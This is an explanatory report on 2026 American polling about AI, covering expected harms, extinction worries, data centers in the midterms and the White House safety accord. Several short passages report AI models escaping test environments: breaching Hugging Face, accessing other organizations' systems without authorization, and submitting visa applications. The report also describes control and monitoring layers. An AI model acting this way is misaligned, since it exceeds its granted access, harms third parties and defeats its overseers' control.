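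A referendum on a pause would give voters a yes-or-no choice, like the Data for Progress poll, and the pause might start with two-thirds support. Members of Congress can choose among several bills, including ones that require safety measures and let development continue. Their choice is closer to Quinnipiac's question, on which about three in ten people supported a halt.

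## Harm in daily life and the threat to human survival

In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 53 percent of adults said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac had asked the question twice before.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |
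| More harm, among those with an opinion | 54% | 62% | 61% |

The 9-point rise since April 2025 in the share expecting more harm is too large to be chance, but the 4-point fall in the share expecting more good could be. Up to March, the share with no opinion shrank more than the share expecting more good did. Each poll drew a new sample, so the figures can't show which people changed their minds.

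The 2-point fall since March is well within sampling error, so the Hugging Face breach and the warnings from AI executives had no measurable effect on this answer. The polls could have missed a small effect, since they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. But there was reason to expect little change, because the breaches hit technology companies, and people whose daily contact with AI is a bank's chatbot or a child's homework had no obvious reason to answer differently.

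The increase up to March probably came mostly from households with incomes of $50,000 or more. In April 2025, 59% of people with household incomes below $50,000 expected more harm than good, compared with 30% of those above $200,000. By March 2026 the figures were 60% and 41%. The top bracket is small, so its 11-point rise may be partly chance. But the national figure also rose 11 points, while the figure for the lowest bracket rose only one.

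In April 2025, 53% of people felt that AI affected their day-to-day lives a lot or some, and in March 2026, 50% did. Pessimistic predictions about AI became more common over that period, even though people did not report that it was affecting them more.

### Jobs, schools and health care

Expectations for jobs worsened more than expectations for daily life. In March 2026, 70% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. The share expecting more opportunities fell from 13% to 7%.

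Workers were much less worried about their own jobs. Thirty percent of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier and 24% in May 2023, according to trend tables from Quinnipiac University (2026). Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that people seem readier to predict a tougher market than to imagine losing out themselves. Both answers can be right, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer opportunities for everyone but most workers would still have their jobs.

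Other pollsters also found large majorities expecting fewer jobs. In the May poll by CBS News (2026), 65% expected AI to decrease the number of jobs in the United States, 18% expected an increase and 17% expected no effect. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Gallup's figure rose less than half as much as Quinnipiac's, perhaps because so many people already expected losses within ten years.

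Worry about losing their own jobs does not fully explain why people expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March, 32% of white-collar workers and 22% of blue-collar workers were concerned that AI would make their jobs obsolete. Yet blue-collar workers were, if anything, more likely to expect more harm than good, by 59% to 50%. Each group had only about 300 respondents, so the gap in job concern barely exceeds sampling error and the gap in expected harm falls just short of it. Both worries were more common among women than men. 39% of employed women were concerned about their jobs, compared with 23% of employed men, and 61% of women overall expected more harm than good, compared with 49% of men.

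People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on education than on their daily lives. In March, 64% thought AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% in April 2025, while 27% thought it would do more good. Quinnipiac did not ask why, but a likely reason appears in its April 2025 survey, in which 83% of adults were concerned that AI would diminish the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves, including 54% who were very concerned.

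In March, 45% expected AI to do more harm than good in health care, and 43% expected more good than harm. A year earlier, 59% had expected more good and 24% more harm, but that question was about "medical advances". The two results don't show that people lost faith in medical AI, because an advance is good by definition, while health care also includes bills and insurers. Even in the 2025 survey, 71% were uncomfortable with an AI tool screening health insurance claims.

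Quinnipiac also asked in March how people would want their medical scans read if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Eighty-one percent wanted both the AI and a human, 14% wanted only a human, and 3% wanted only the AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, saw this as a sign of distrust. The 14% certainly showed distrust, since they would give up accuracy to avoid the AI. But the question compared the AI only with a human working alone, so someone who trusted the AI completely could still choose both, hoping each would catch the other's mistakes.

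### More use, little trust

Pessimism grew while more people were using AI. In March, 51% had used it to research a topic they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. The share using it to analyze data rose from 17% to 27%, and the share creating images from 16% to 24%.

The share of people who never use AI appeared to fall from 33% to 27%, but Quinnipiac changed how it counted them. In 2025, interviewers asked how often people used AI tools, with "never" as one of the answers, and did not ask those who chose it about particular activities. In 2026, the 27% had to volunteer that they had never used AI. People are less likely to give an answer they are not offered, so at least part of the fall may come from the change in method. The rise in using AI for research may also be slightly inflated, because some people who think of themselves as non-users remember using AI once an interviewer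 names an activity.

AI use may also have stopped growing during 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 16% of adults surveyed in February and March had not used AI in the past month, compared with 21% in June and July.

Trust in AI's answers hardly changed. In March, 21% thought they could trust information generated by AI most or almost all of the time, compared with 22% in April 2025. About three-quarters in both polls thought they could trust it only some of the time or hardly ever.

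Chetan Jaiswal, another Quinnipiac computer scientist, called the contrast between use and trust a contradiction. That seems too strong, because people can use a source they don't fully trust and check what it tells them. A year earlier, O'Neill had described the same low trust as healthy skepticism. Low trust would be a problem for users who don't or can't check. In the March poll, 28% of adults had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated, although 56% were confident they could tell a fake video from an authentic one. People can experience this kind of harm in daily life without ever using a chatbot.

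### The same judgment with other answers to choose from

Gallup found fewer people than Quinnipiac did who thought AI does more harm than good to society, and far fewer who thought it does more good than harm. In Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University, those shares were 39% and 9% of adults. The other 52% thought AI does equal amounts of harm and good, an answer Quinnipiac did not offer.

| Poll | Date | What respondents judged | Good | Equal | Harmful or bad |
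|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Own day-to-day life, in the future | 34% | Not offered | 53% |
| Gallup | 2026 | Society in general | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| ABC News | October 2026 | Society | 42% | Not offered | 57% |
| ABC News | October 2026 | Themselves personally | 50% | Not offered | 49% |

Gallup's middle answer seems to have drawn more heavily from optimists than from pessimists. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than four to one in Gallup's survey but by only about three to two in Quinnipiac's, which had no middle answer. Many of those who tell Quinnipiac that AI will do more good probably think the benefits only slightly outweigh the harms, and would choose a middle answer if they had one. Fewer of the pessimists seem to think the balance is that close.

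Some of the difference must come from asking about society instead of people's own lives. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll, conducted with the Washington Post and the research company Ipsos, that asked the same people about both. Forty-two percent called AI good for society, and 50% called it good for them personally. This 8-point gap is much smaller than the 25 points between Quinnipiac's 34% and Gallup's 9%, so the middle answer could also have had a large effect.

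The ABC News poll also found that critics of AI felt more strongly than its supporters. Seventeen percent of respondents called AI extremely bad for society, and 2% called it extremely good. Asked about its effects on them personally, 15% said extremely bad and 3% said extremely good.

People were much more positive about AI's effect on themselves in the poll ABC News reported than in Quinnipiac's, where only 34% expected more good than harm in their daily lives. This may be partly because ABC News reported whether people think AI is good for them now, while Quinnipiac asked what it will do. Someone can like having a chatbot that writes cover letters and still expect AI to make jobs harder to find or keep in a few years.

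A Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters in April fits this explanation. Balara reported that voters who thought AI hurts people's daily lives outnumbered those who thought it helps by only 5 points, compared with Quinnipiac's 21-point gap the month before. But the Fox News sample excluded unregistered adults, so the tense may not account for the whole difference.

Wording can reverse the balance. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025. When asked about AI in science and technology, 45% thought it makes life better for the average person and 35% thought it makes life worse. The mention of science probably brought medicines to mind more readily than layoffs. The balance was favorable even though nearly half of respondents considered AI very or extremely risky for society.

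In Gallup's longer series, the share seeing more harm than good from AI was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac first asked its question in April 2025, after two years of improving attitudes by Gallup's measure. The rise in Quinnipiac's polls since then is real, but opinion may only have returned to its 2023 level, not reached a new low. The exception is adults under 30, among whom the share seeing more harm rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, mostly in the last year.

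### Concern about human survival

In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Quinnipiac gave no earlier result for this question, so it is unclear whether the events of the summer changed the answers.

The 73% who were very or somewhat concerned did not estimate how likely the threat is. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so a person who gives AI a 1% chance of wiping out humanity can reasonably be very concerned. Another person might think extinction quite likely but feel little concern, because they expect it in the distant future or believe nobody can prevent it.

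The words "could potentially" also make the question easy to agree with, since respondents only had to be uneasy about a possible threat to human survival, and such a threat need not lead to extinction.

Some answers may reflect general unease about AI more than a view about extinction. In March, when Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI without naming any danger, 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. Six months later, when it asked about human extinction, 38% were again very concerned. If respondents had considered extinction separately from AI in general, one might expect the two figures to differ more.

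Politico came closer to asking about probability. The London research company Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online for it from September 13 to 15, less than two weeks before Quinnipiac's poll. Seventeen percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, The Express Tribune reported. These shares add up to the 63% in Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), although other outlets wrote of "about two-thirds". Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

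Politico's answers are still words rather than numbers, so one respondent might call a 5% chance of extinction moderate while another calls it enormous. "Almost certain" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the risk almost certainly exists or that the disaster will almost certainly happen.

In an October poll by ABC News and its partners, 33% of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. More saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make decisions without it (62%) and increasing economic inequality (54%). Respondents evidently distinguished between dangers when they had a list to compare. About as many people saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier (34%) as saw a high risk of extinction.

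In an earlier poll by the magazine The Argument, a somewhat lower share of respondents, 27%, thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The poll surveyed 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026.

| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |
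| Politico | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Very concerned about a threat to human survival | 38% |
| Politico | September 2026 | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
| ABC News | October 2026 | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument, registered voters | May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

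About three in ten Americans say that AI is likely to end humanity or has a high risk of doing so, less than half the share who are concerned about that outcome. The polls don't show whether the three in ten are mostly the same people as Quinnipiac's 38%. The Argument's figure may be lower because its wording was stricter, because it sampled voters, or because it finished interviewing before the Hugging Face breach became public.

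Even people who call extinction likely may not firmly believe it. Only 6% of The Argument's respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. More than nine in ten of the people who thought AI was likely to kill everyone thus considered at least two other issues more important. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people who don't see its effects in their own lives. The results would look the same if some people called extinction likely to express dislike of AI, as they may do because a survey answer has no consequences for them.

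The only trend on this subject covers three years and suggests that concern has grown among liberals but not conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. The latest figures in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* are 61% and 44%. Two readings so far apart can't show how much of the increase among liberals happened in the summer of 2026.

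Many Americans believed the executives who issued warnings that summer. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products look more powerful or important. Although 74% of adults have little or no trust in those leaders, people tend to believe a seller who admits that the product is dangerous, even if they distrust the seller's other claims.

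Not everyone who believed in the danger wanted companies to stop. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, while 31% preferred to continue because of the benefits. Support for a pause was 18 points higher than the 30% who chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll, where slowing down was also an option, but well below the roughly two-thirds who support a pause when pollsters offer no competing policy. Politico's alternative was more attractive than most because it included a reason to continue. The pause option also included the claim that today's AI is good enough, which not everyone who fears AI would accept.

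### Misuse by people or AI agents acting alone

Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33% chose agents. The 19-point lead is far larger than sampling error could explain.

O'Neill concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The poll shows only that more respondents chose this danger, because they had to pick one and could not say how much either worried them. Someone terrified of both but slightly more afraid of terrorists would have given the same answer as someone who considered rogue agents a fantasy. The share of respondents worried about agents is therefore at least 33%, and probably well above that.

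At least 40% of adults were concerned about AI threatening human survival but did not name autonomous agents as their greater concern. Many of them may have been thinking of people using AI to make a biological weapon or fight a war, so the 73% is not a reliable count of people who fear that machines will take over.

Human misuse is also easier to picture because people have seen some of it. In April 2025, 86% of adults were concerned about political leaders using AI to spread fake or misleading information, including 63% who were very concerned. The share who were very concerned about human survival in September 2026 was 25 points lower. In March 2026, 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. In both cases, the worry is partly about the person who decides how to use the technology.

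The two dangers are not always easy to tell apart. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking abilities, so humans had set the task but not chosen the victim. A respondent could count that as an agent acting by itself or as a company being careless. Carelessness fits neither answer well, since nobody at the company was using AI to do harm.

The independent safety standards that 86% supported could address misuse, runaway agents or both. Checking who uses the most capable systems would help against misuse, while being able to shut a model down quickly would help against runaway agents. A developer could do one well and the other badly. Standards that dealt only with runaway agents would not address misuse, which more than half of adults found more worrying.

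## AI and data centers in the 2026 midterm elections

On September 29 the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. The figure most likely comes from the same calls as the AI results. If so, its margin of error is about 4 points, rather than the 3.5 for all adults, because it excludes adults who are not registered.

Voters do not necessarily vote for the candidate whose position on AI they prefer. In the same release, 51% of voters wanted the Democrats to win the House of Representatives and 39% wanted the Republicans to. At least 20% of voters therefore preferred candidates who back stricter guardrails but did not say they wanted a Democratic House. Many of them presumably voted Republican, regardless of their Republican candidate's position on AI.

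### Which party people trust on AI

Quinnipiac also asked which party would do a better job on seven issues. On AI, 42% of registered voters chose the Democrats and 29% chose the Republicans. Another 13% volunteered that there was no difference, and 16% gave no opinion. Each party had its lowest share on AI, and no more than 6% gave no opinion on any other issue.

The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI is too large to be chance, but it is almost the same as their 12-point lead on the House question, so it may reflect the general mood more than anything either party had said about AI. The Democrats led by 24 points on health care, so voters were evidently responding to that issue in particular.

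The AP-NORC Center, by contrast, found that few adults thought either party had the advantage on AI. Its result includes people who are not registered to vote, who tend to follow politics less, but this can't explain much of the gap. If registered voters make up about three-quarters of adults and 71% of them pick a party, then about 53% of all adults would pick one even if no unregistered adults did.

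The answer options matter more. When Fox News asked registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, Balara reported, leaving 3% for all other answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, which let people decline to choose but didn't list that as an option, 29% named neither party. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Agreeing with a party is a stricter test than thinking it the better of two, but the pattern suggests that many people choose a party on AI mainly because a pollster asks them to.

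### A data center in one's own community

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, buildings full of servers that use a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. In September, 72% of adults told Quinnipiac they would oppose an AI data center in their community, and 21% said they would support one, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Opposition was 65% in March, and the 7-point rise is larger than sampling error can explain.

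In a March Quinnipiac University poll, opponents of data centers gave mostly practical reasons for their opposition. Seventy-two percent chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise; respondents could choose more than one. None of these objections concerns the safety of AI models.

*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) provides the best evidence that opinion on data centers moves separately from opinion on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19, mostly online, from a panel recruited by random sampling. Sixty-one percent opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49% in February and March. Over the same period, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed, nor did the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country (42%, then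 39%).

Among the 1,241 people whom the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed both times, opposition to data centers rose by 12.5 points, with a 95% range of 9 to 16, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the change. Only strong opposition increased, from 31% to 44% of the full sample, while milder opposition fell from 18% to 16%. Opposition rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 41% to 57% among people aged 65 and over, so the groups that had been least opposed moved at least as much as the rest.

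The survey ended two days before OpenAI said its models had caused the Hugging Face breach, so news about rogue AI agents can't have caused the rise. Rising electricity prices are a likelier cause, since many people blamed data centers for them.

Majorities of both heavy AI users (60%) and people who had not used AI in the past month (64%) opposed a local data center. The two groups differed more on AI's impact on the country, which 29% of heavy users and 54% of non-users expected to be negative.

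Quinnipiac's 72% and Annenberg's 61% are not directly comparable, because Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and 25% did. Among people who took a side, the results are closer, with 81% opposed in Annenberg's survey and 77% in Quinnipiac's. The neutral option may explain why Annenberg measured a bigger rise in opposition. Some people could move from neutral to opposed, whereas Quinnipiac had already pressed most of them to take a side in March.

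Some opposition to data centers goes beyond local concerns such as noise. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters from October 27 to 30, asked whether building new data centers was good or bad for the country. Fifty-two percent called it bad and 26% called it good. The question described data centers as places for storing and transmitting data and did not mention AI.

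### How much AI mattered to voters

The share of people who call AI an important issue depends heavily on how many issues they can name. The two extreme figures come from Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), which reports a survey of 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts, and from an October AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, reported by EconoTimes. The other two come from polls by The Argument and Navigator.

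| Poll | Date in 2026 | Issues each person could name | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, competitive districts | May | One, as the top priority for Congress | 1% |
| The Argument | May–June | Two | 6% |
| Navigator Research, national | October | Five | 21% |
| AP-NORC | October | Apparently any number | 35% |

AI came well behind other issues even in AP-NORC's poll. Eighty-five percent of adults named the economy as one of the most important issues for their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. The polls were taken on different dates, so some of the rise down the table may be a real increase in interest over the summer. But AI is unlikely to decide many votes when a third of people call it important and almost nobody puts it first.

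Data centers mattered somewhat more to voters than these figures might suggest. In Gallup's October survey of registered voters, 30% rated data center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. The economy, health care and the Iran war led the list, with 47% rating the war extremely important (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

For an issue to affect how people vote, candidates also have to disagree about it. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress on AI from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Republicans and Democrats had similar averages on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They clearly differed only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voters angry about a data center therefore had an easier choice than voters who wanted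 stricter guardrails, who would often have found little difference between the two candidates.

*With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reported that 61% of registered voters disliked elected officials who support building data centers in their area, while 8% liked them. Among Democratic voters, 75% disliked such officials. Among Republican voters, 44% disliked them and 14% liked them, which leaves about four in ten who didn't mind either way. Attacking data centers was therefore safe for a Democratic campaign, because it pleased most Democrats and offended few Republicans.

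After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote. AI came last, at 1%, according to Cygnal's founder Brent Buchanan, who spoke in a webinar described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). If 1% of voters chose a candidate because of AI and split 80 to 20 for one side, they would change the gap between two candidates by at most 0.6 points, enough to decide only a very close race. The effect would be smaller if some of them would have voted the same way regardless.

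The 1% probably understates the influence of data centers, though. Voters who were angry at data centers over their electricity bills could have told a pollster that they voted on the cost of living. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents also put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### Forty of 41 local votes

On November 3, voters decided measures affecting data centers in 41 local contests, and the side that wanted to limit construction won 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centers and some other projects.

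In 27 of the contests, voters passed measures that restricted or objected to data centers. Seventeen were full or partial bans, 11 of them in Ohio. Others imposed six-month moratoriums in Maine, tightened zoning, or required a local vote before large projects could go ahead. Voters also defeated 13 measures that favored data centers. Four of these would have rezoned residential land in Wilmington, Ohio, for industry, and seven were non-binding statements of support.

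These results are strong evidence about the places that voted. A tendency to answer "yes" can't explain them, because the winning side needed a "yes" in 27 contests and a "no" in 13. Most of the measures also had legal force, so voters were making decisions as well as expressing opinions. The party balance of a place seems to have made little difference, as Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily pointed out at the webinar. That agrees with Annenberg's survey, in which majorities of both parties opposed local data centers.

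Local ballot measures are weaker evidence of national opinion. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 38 measures for 2026 as of September, 20 of them in Ohio. Citizens had put 31 of the 38 on the ballot by petition. People who petition against a project usually oppose it already, so the votes took place mostly where opposition was already organized. In a small town, a petition also doesn't need many people. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, reported that residents of Clarksville, Arkansas, submitted 425 signatures for each of two December 1 referendums on bonds for a data center.

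By November 13, voters across the country had decided 47 such measures in 2026 and favored limits in 46. National polls suggest that most places would have a majority against data centers, and local organizing probably explains why nearly every vote went that way.

A ballot measure also puts the question to everyone who turns out, including people who came to vote about gas prices, and lets them answer it without abandoning their party. That is how opponents of data centers could win almost everywhere they had a measure on the ballot in an election where AI came last among the reasons for people's votes. But the measures were about land, power, taxes and water. No voter could approve or reject independent safety standards for AI models, so the 86% support for them in Quinnipiac's poll has not been tested at the ballot box.

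### Candidates and advertising

Democrats won control of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. Data centers were an issue in many campaigns. In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darlene Graham after running advertisements that tied Graham to data centers and to President Trump. Newsweek reported that Graham had received $4.5 million from AI donors. In Ohio, Senator Jon Husted lost after Sherrod Brown accused him of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Husted had sponsored a bill to keep consumers from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers require, but it did not pass.

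Some winners credited the issue. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to win the post of Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, said that promising to fight data centers was critical to winning, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Ranchers had told Tucker they feared for their water. A winning candidate is not the best judge of why people voted, especially in a year when many other Democrats won without that promise. Still, concern about water is a plausible reason for a rancher to cross party lines.

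Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, according to AdImpact, which tracks political advertising. Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, which would put their share above $285 million. Newsweek gives a much lower figure, $140 million, for advertising against data centers by Democratic campaigns and their allies. The lower figure may leave out advertisements that only mentioned data centers in passing. Either sum is large for an issue that few voters put first, and campaign strategists seem to have thought data centers were a good way to talk about the cost of living.

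The AI industry spent heavily too. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, and its affiliates supported candidates from both parties. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that super PACs favorable to AI struggled to turn their spending into victories. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Wins and losses are a rough measure of what such money achieves, because donors often give most to candidates who are in trouble. A group that supports both parties may also care less about who wins than about how the winners vote on regulation.

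The issue most clearly affected what candidates promised. David Crowley, the Democrat who won the governorship of Wisconsin, first opposed any moratorium on data centers, then supported one under pressure from a Republican opponent. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, according to Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure but had not seen the governors' private polling.

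Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so changing course did not determine whether a governor won. Pennsylvania also shows that an unpopular record on data centers can do a candidate little harm. In July the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% of the state's registered voters would oppose an AI data center in their community. It also found that 24% approved of Shapiro's handling of the matter, 34% disapproved and 42% had no opinion.

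### How much of the Democratic victory to credit to AI

Several news outlets said data centers played a large part in the result. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, called hatred of data centers the clearest lesson of the Democratic wave. Newsweek concluded that the most pro-AI lawmakers were the most likely to lose, noting that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were rated AI boosters on its scorecard.

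Newsweek's conclusion doesn't follow from that count, because Newsweek gave no comparable figure for the Republicans who won. If nearly nine in ten of all House Republicans were boosters, the losers were typical of their party. Even if boosters lost more often, they may have represented closer districts. A fair test would compare boosters and skeptics in districts that were about equally competitive before the campaign.

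Voters also had other reasons to turn against the Republicans. Trump's approval had fallen to 30% of adults in the survey by Kiley and colleagues, and 44% of registered voters saw their vote for Congress as a vote against him. In the *National Pre-election Study*, 66% of likely voters said gas prices were rising where they lived. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), leaving at most about three in ten for all other issues combined. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) used the same survey of voters in all 50 states to explain the result and described most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump.

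The Democrats would therefore very probably have won the House without AI. Quinnipiac had them ahead by 11 points in its September 10 poll and by 12 in its September 29 release, so several weeks of alarming news about AI made no visible difference to the race. Data centers may have added to the victory by giving voters something to blame for their electricity bills, but no one has measured how many votes this added. It could have mattered in a close race, such as a rural one in a state short of water.

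Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor it examined supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centers, including 12 who supported bans or moratoriums, ABC News reported. Because so many winners held this position, it can't have separated winners from losers in many races. The effect on policy is easier to see, since data center developers will face skeptical governors of both parties. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds.

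## How US rules and proposals compare with what respondents supported

The 86% who supported independent safety standards could have meant anything from a written code to a license. Four tests make it easier to compare actual measures with Quinnipiac's question:

- Is the measure binding, so that a company that ignores it faces a legal penalty?
- Does someone other than the developer write the standard?
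- Does an outsider check that the company complies?
- Can someone other than the developer hold back a model that fails?

Quinnipiac's wording covers only the first two, with "requiring" and "independent". Verasight's June survey supports including the others, because large majorities favored both independent review and a federal power to block risky systems. A law could therefore match Quinnipiac's wording without an audit or a power to block, but many of the same people would probably find it incomplete.

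### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

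*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

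The external auditor comes closest to what Quinnipiac asked about. But the auditor assesses whether the company's own controls work, and no outside body decides what those controls must achieve. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so any common standard would come from the industry. Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026) that Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other". Competitors have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they also share an interest in standards that all of them can easily meet.

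Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced a way to enforce it. Most respondents in the AI Policy Institute's June survey had preferred required review to voluntary review, though that question did not mention outside auditors.

On the day of the signing, Trump also promised that the government would not support calls for "guardrails" or other restrictions (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's controls are guardrails in the ordinary sense, so Trump was presumably objecting to the government imposing them. The accord's text is less absolute and leaves room for turning the same steps into law later.

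The accord's controls apply during training as well as after deployment, which is one advantage over a license to release. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents.

It is uncertain whether companies will restrain themselves without a legal duty. Voluntary restraint depends on managers heeding safety concerns, and OpenAI's recent record is mixed. On September 28 it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, although no law required it to. The next day, The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models breached Hugging Face.

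### What the companies have agreed to since

In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, Carter reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

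The task force is also setting up a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. No new rules back this warning, so they would have to rely on the government's existing powers to enforce it.

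The accord contained no dates. On December 3 the task force and the six companies met and agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

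An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company must have minimum standards, which the company will set itself. The auditor has no deadline to finish. The findings go to a committee of the company's board, and unless the company publishes them, the public will have to rely on the company's account of the result.

### Early access for the government

Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that set up a different voluntary arrangement. The government develops classified benchmarks of how well a model can carry out or defend against cyberattacks, and uses them to identify "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can then give the government and selected partners early access so they can strengthen their defenses. The order rules out any mandatory license or clearance, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial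 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

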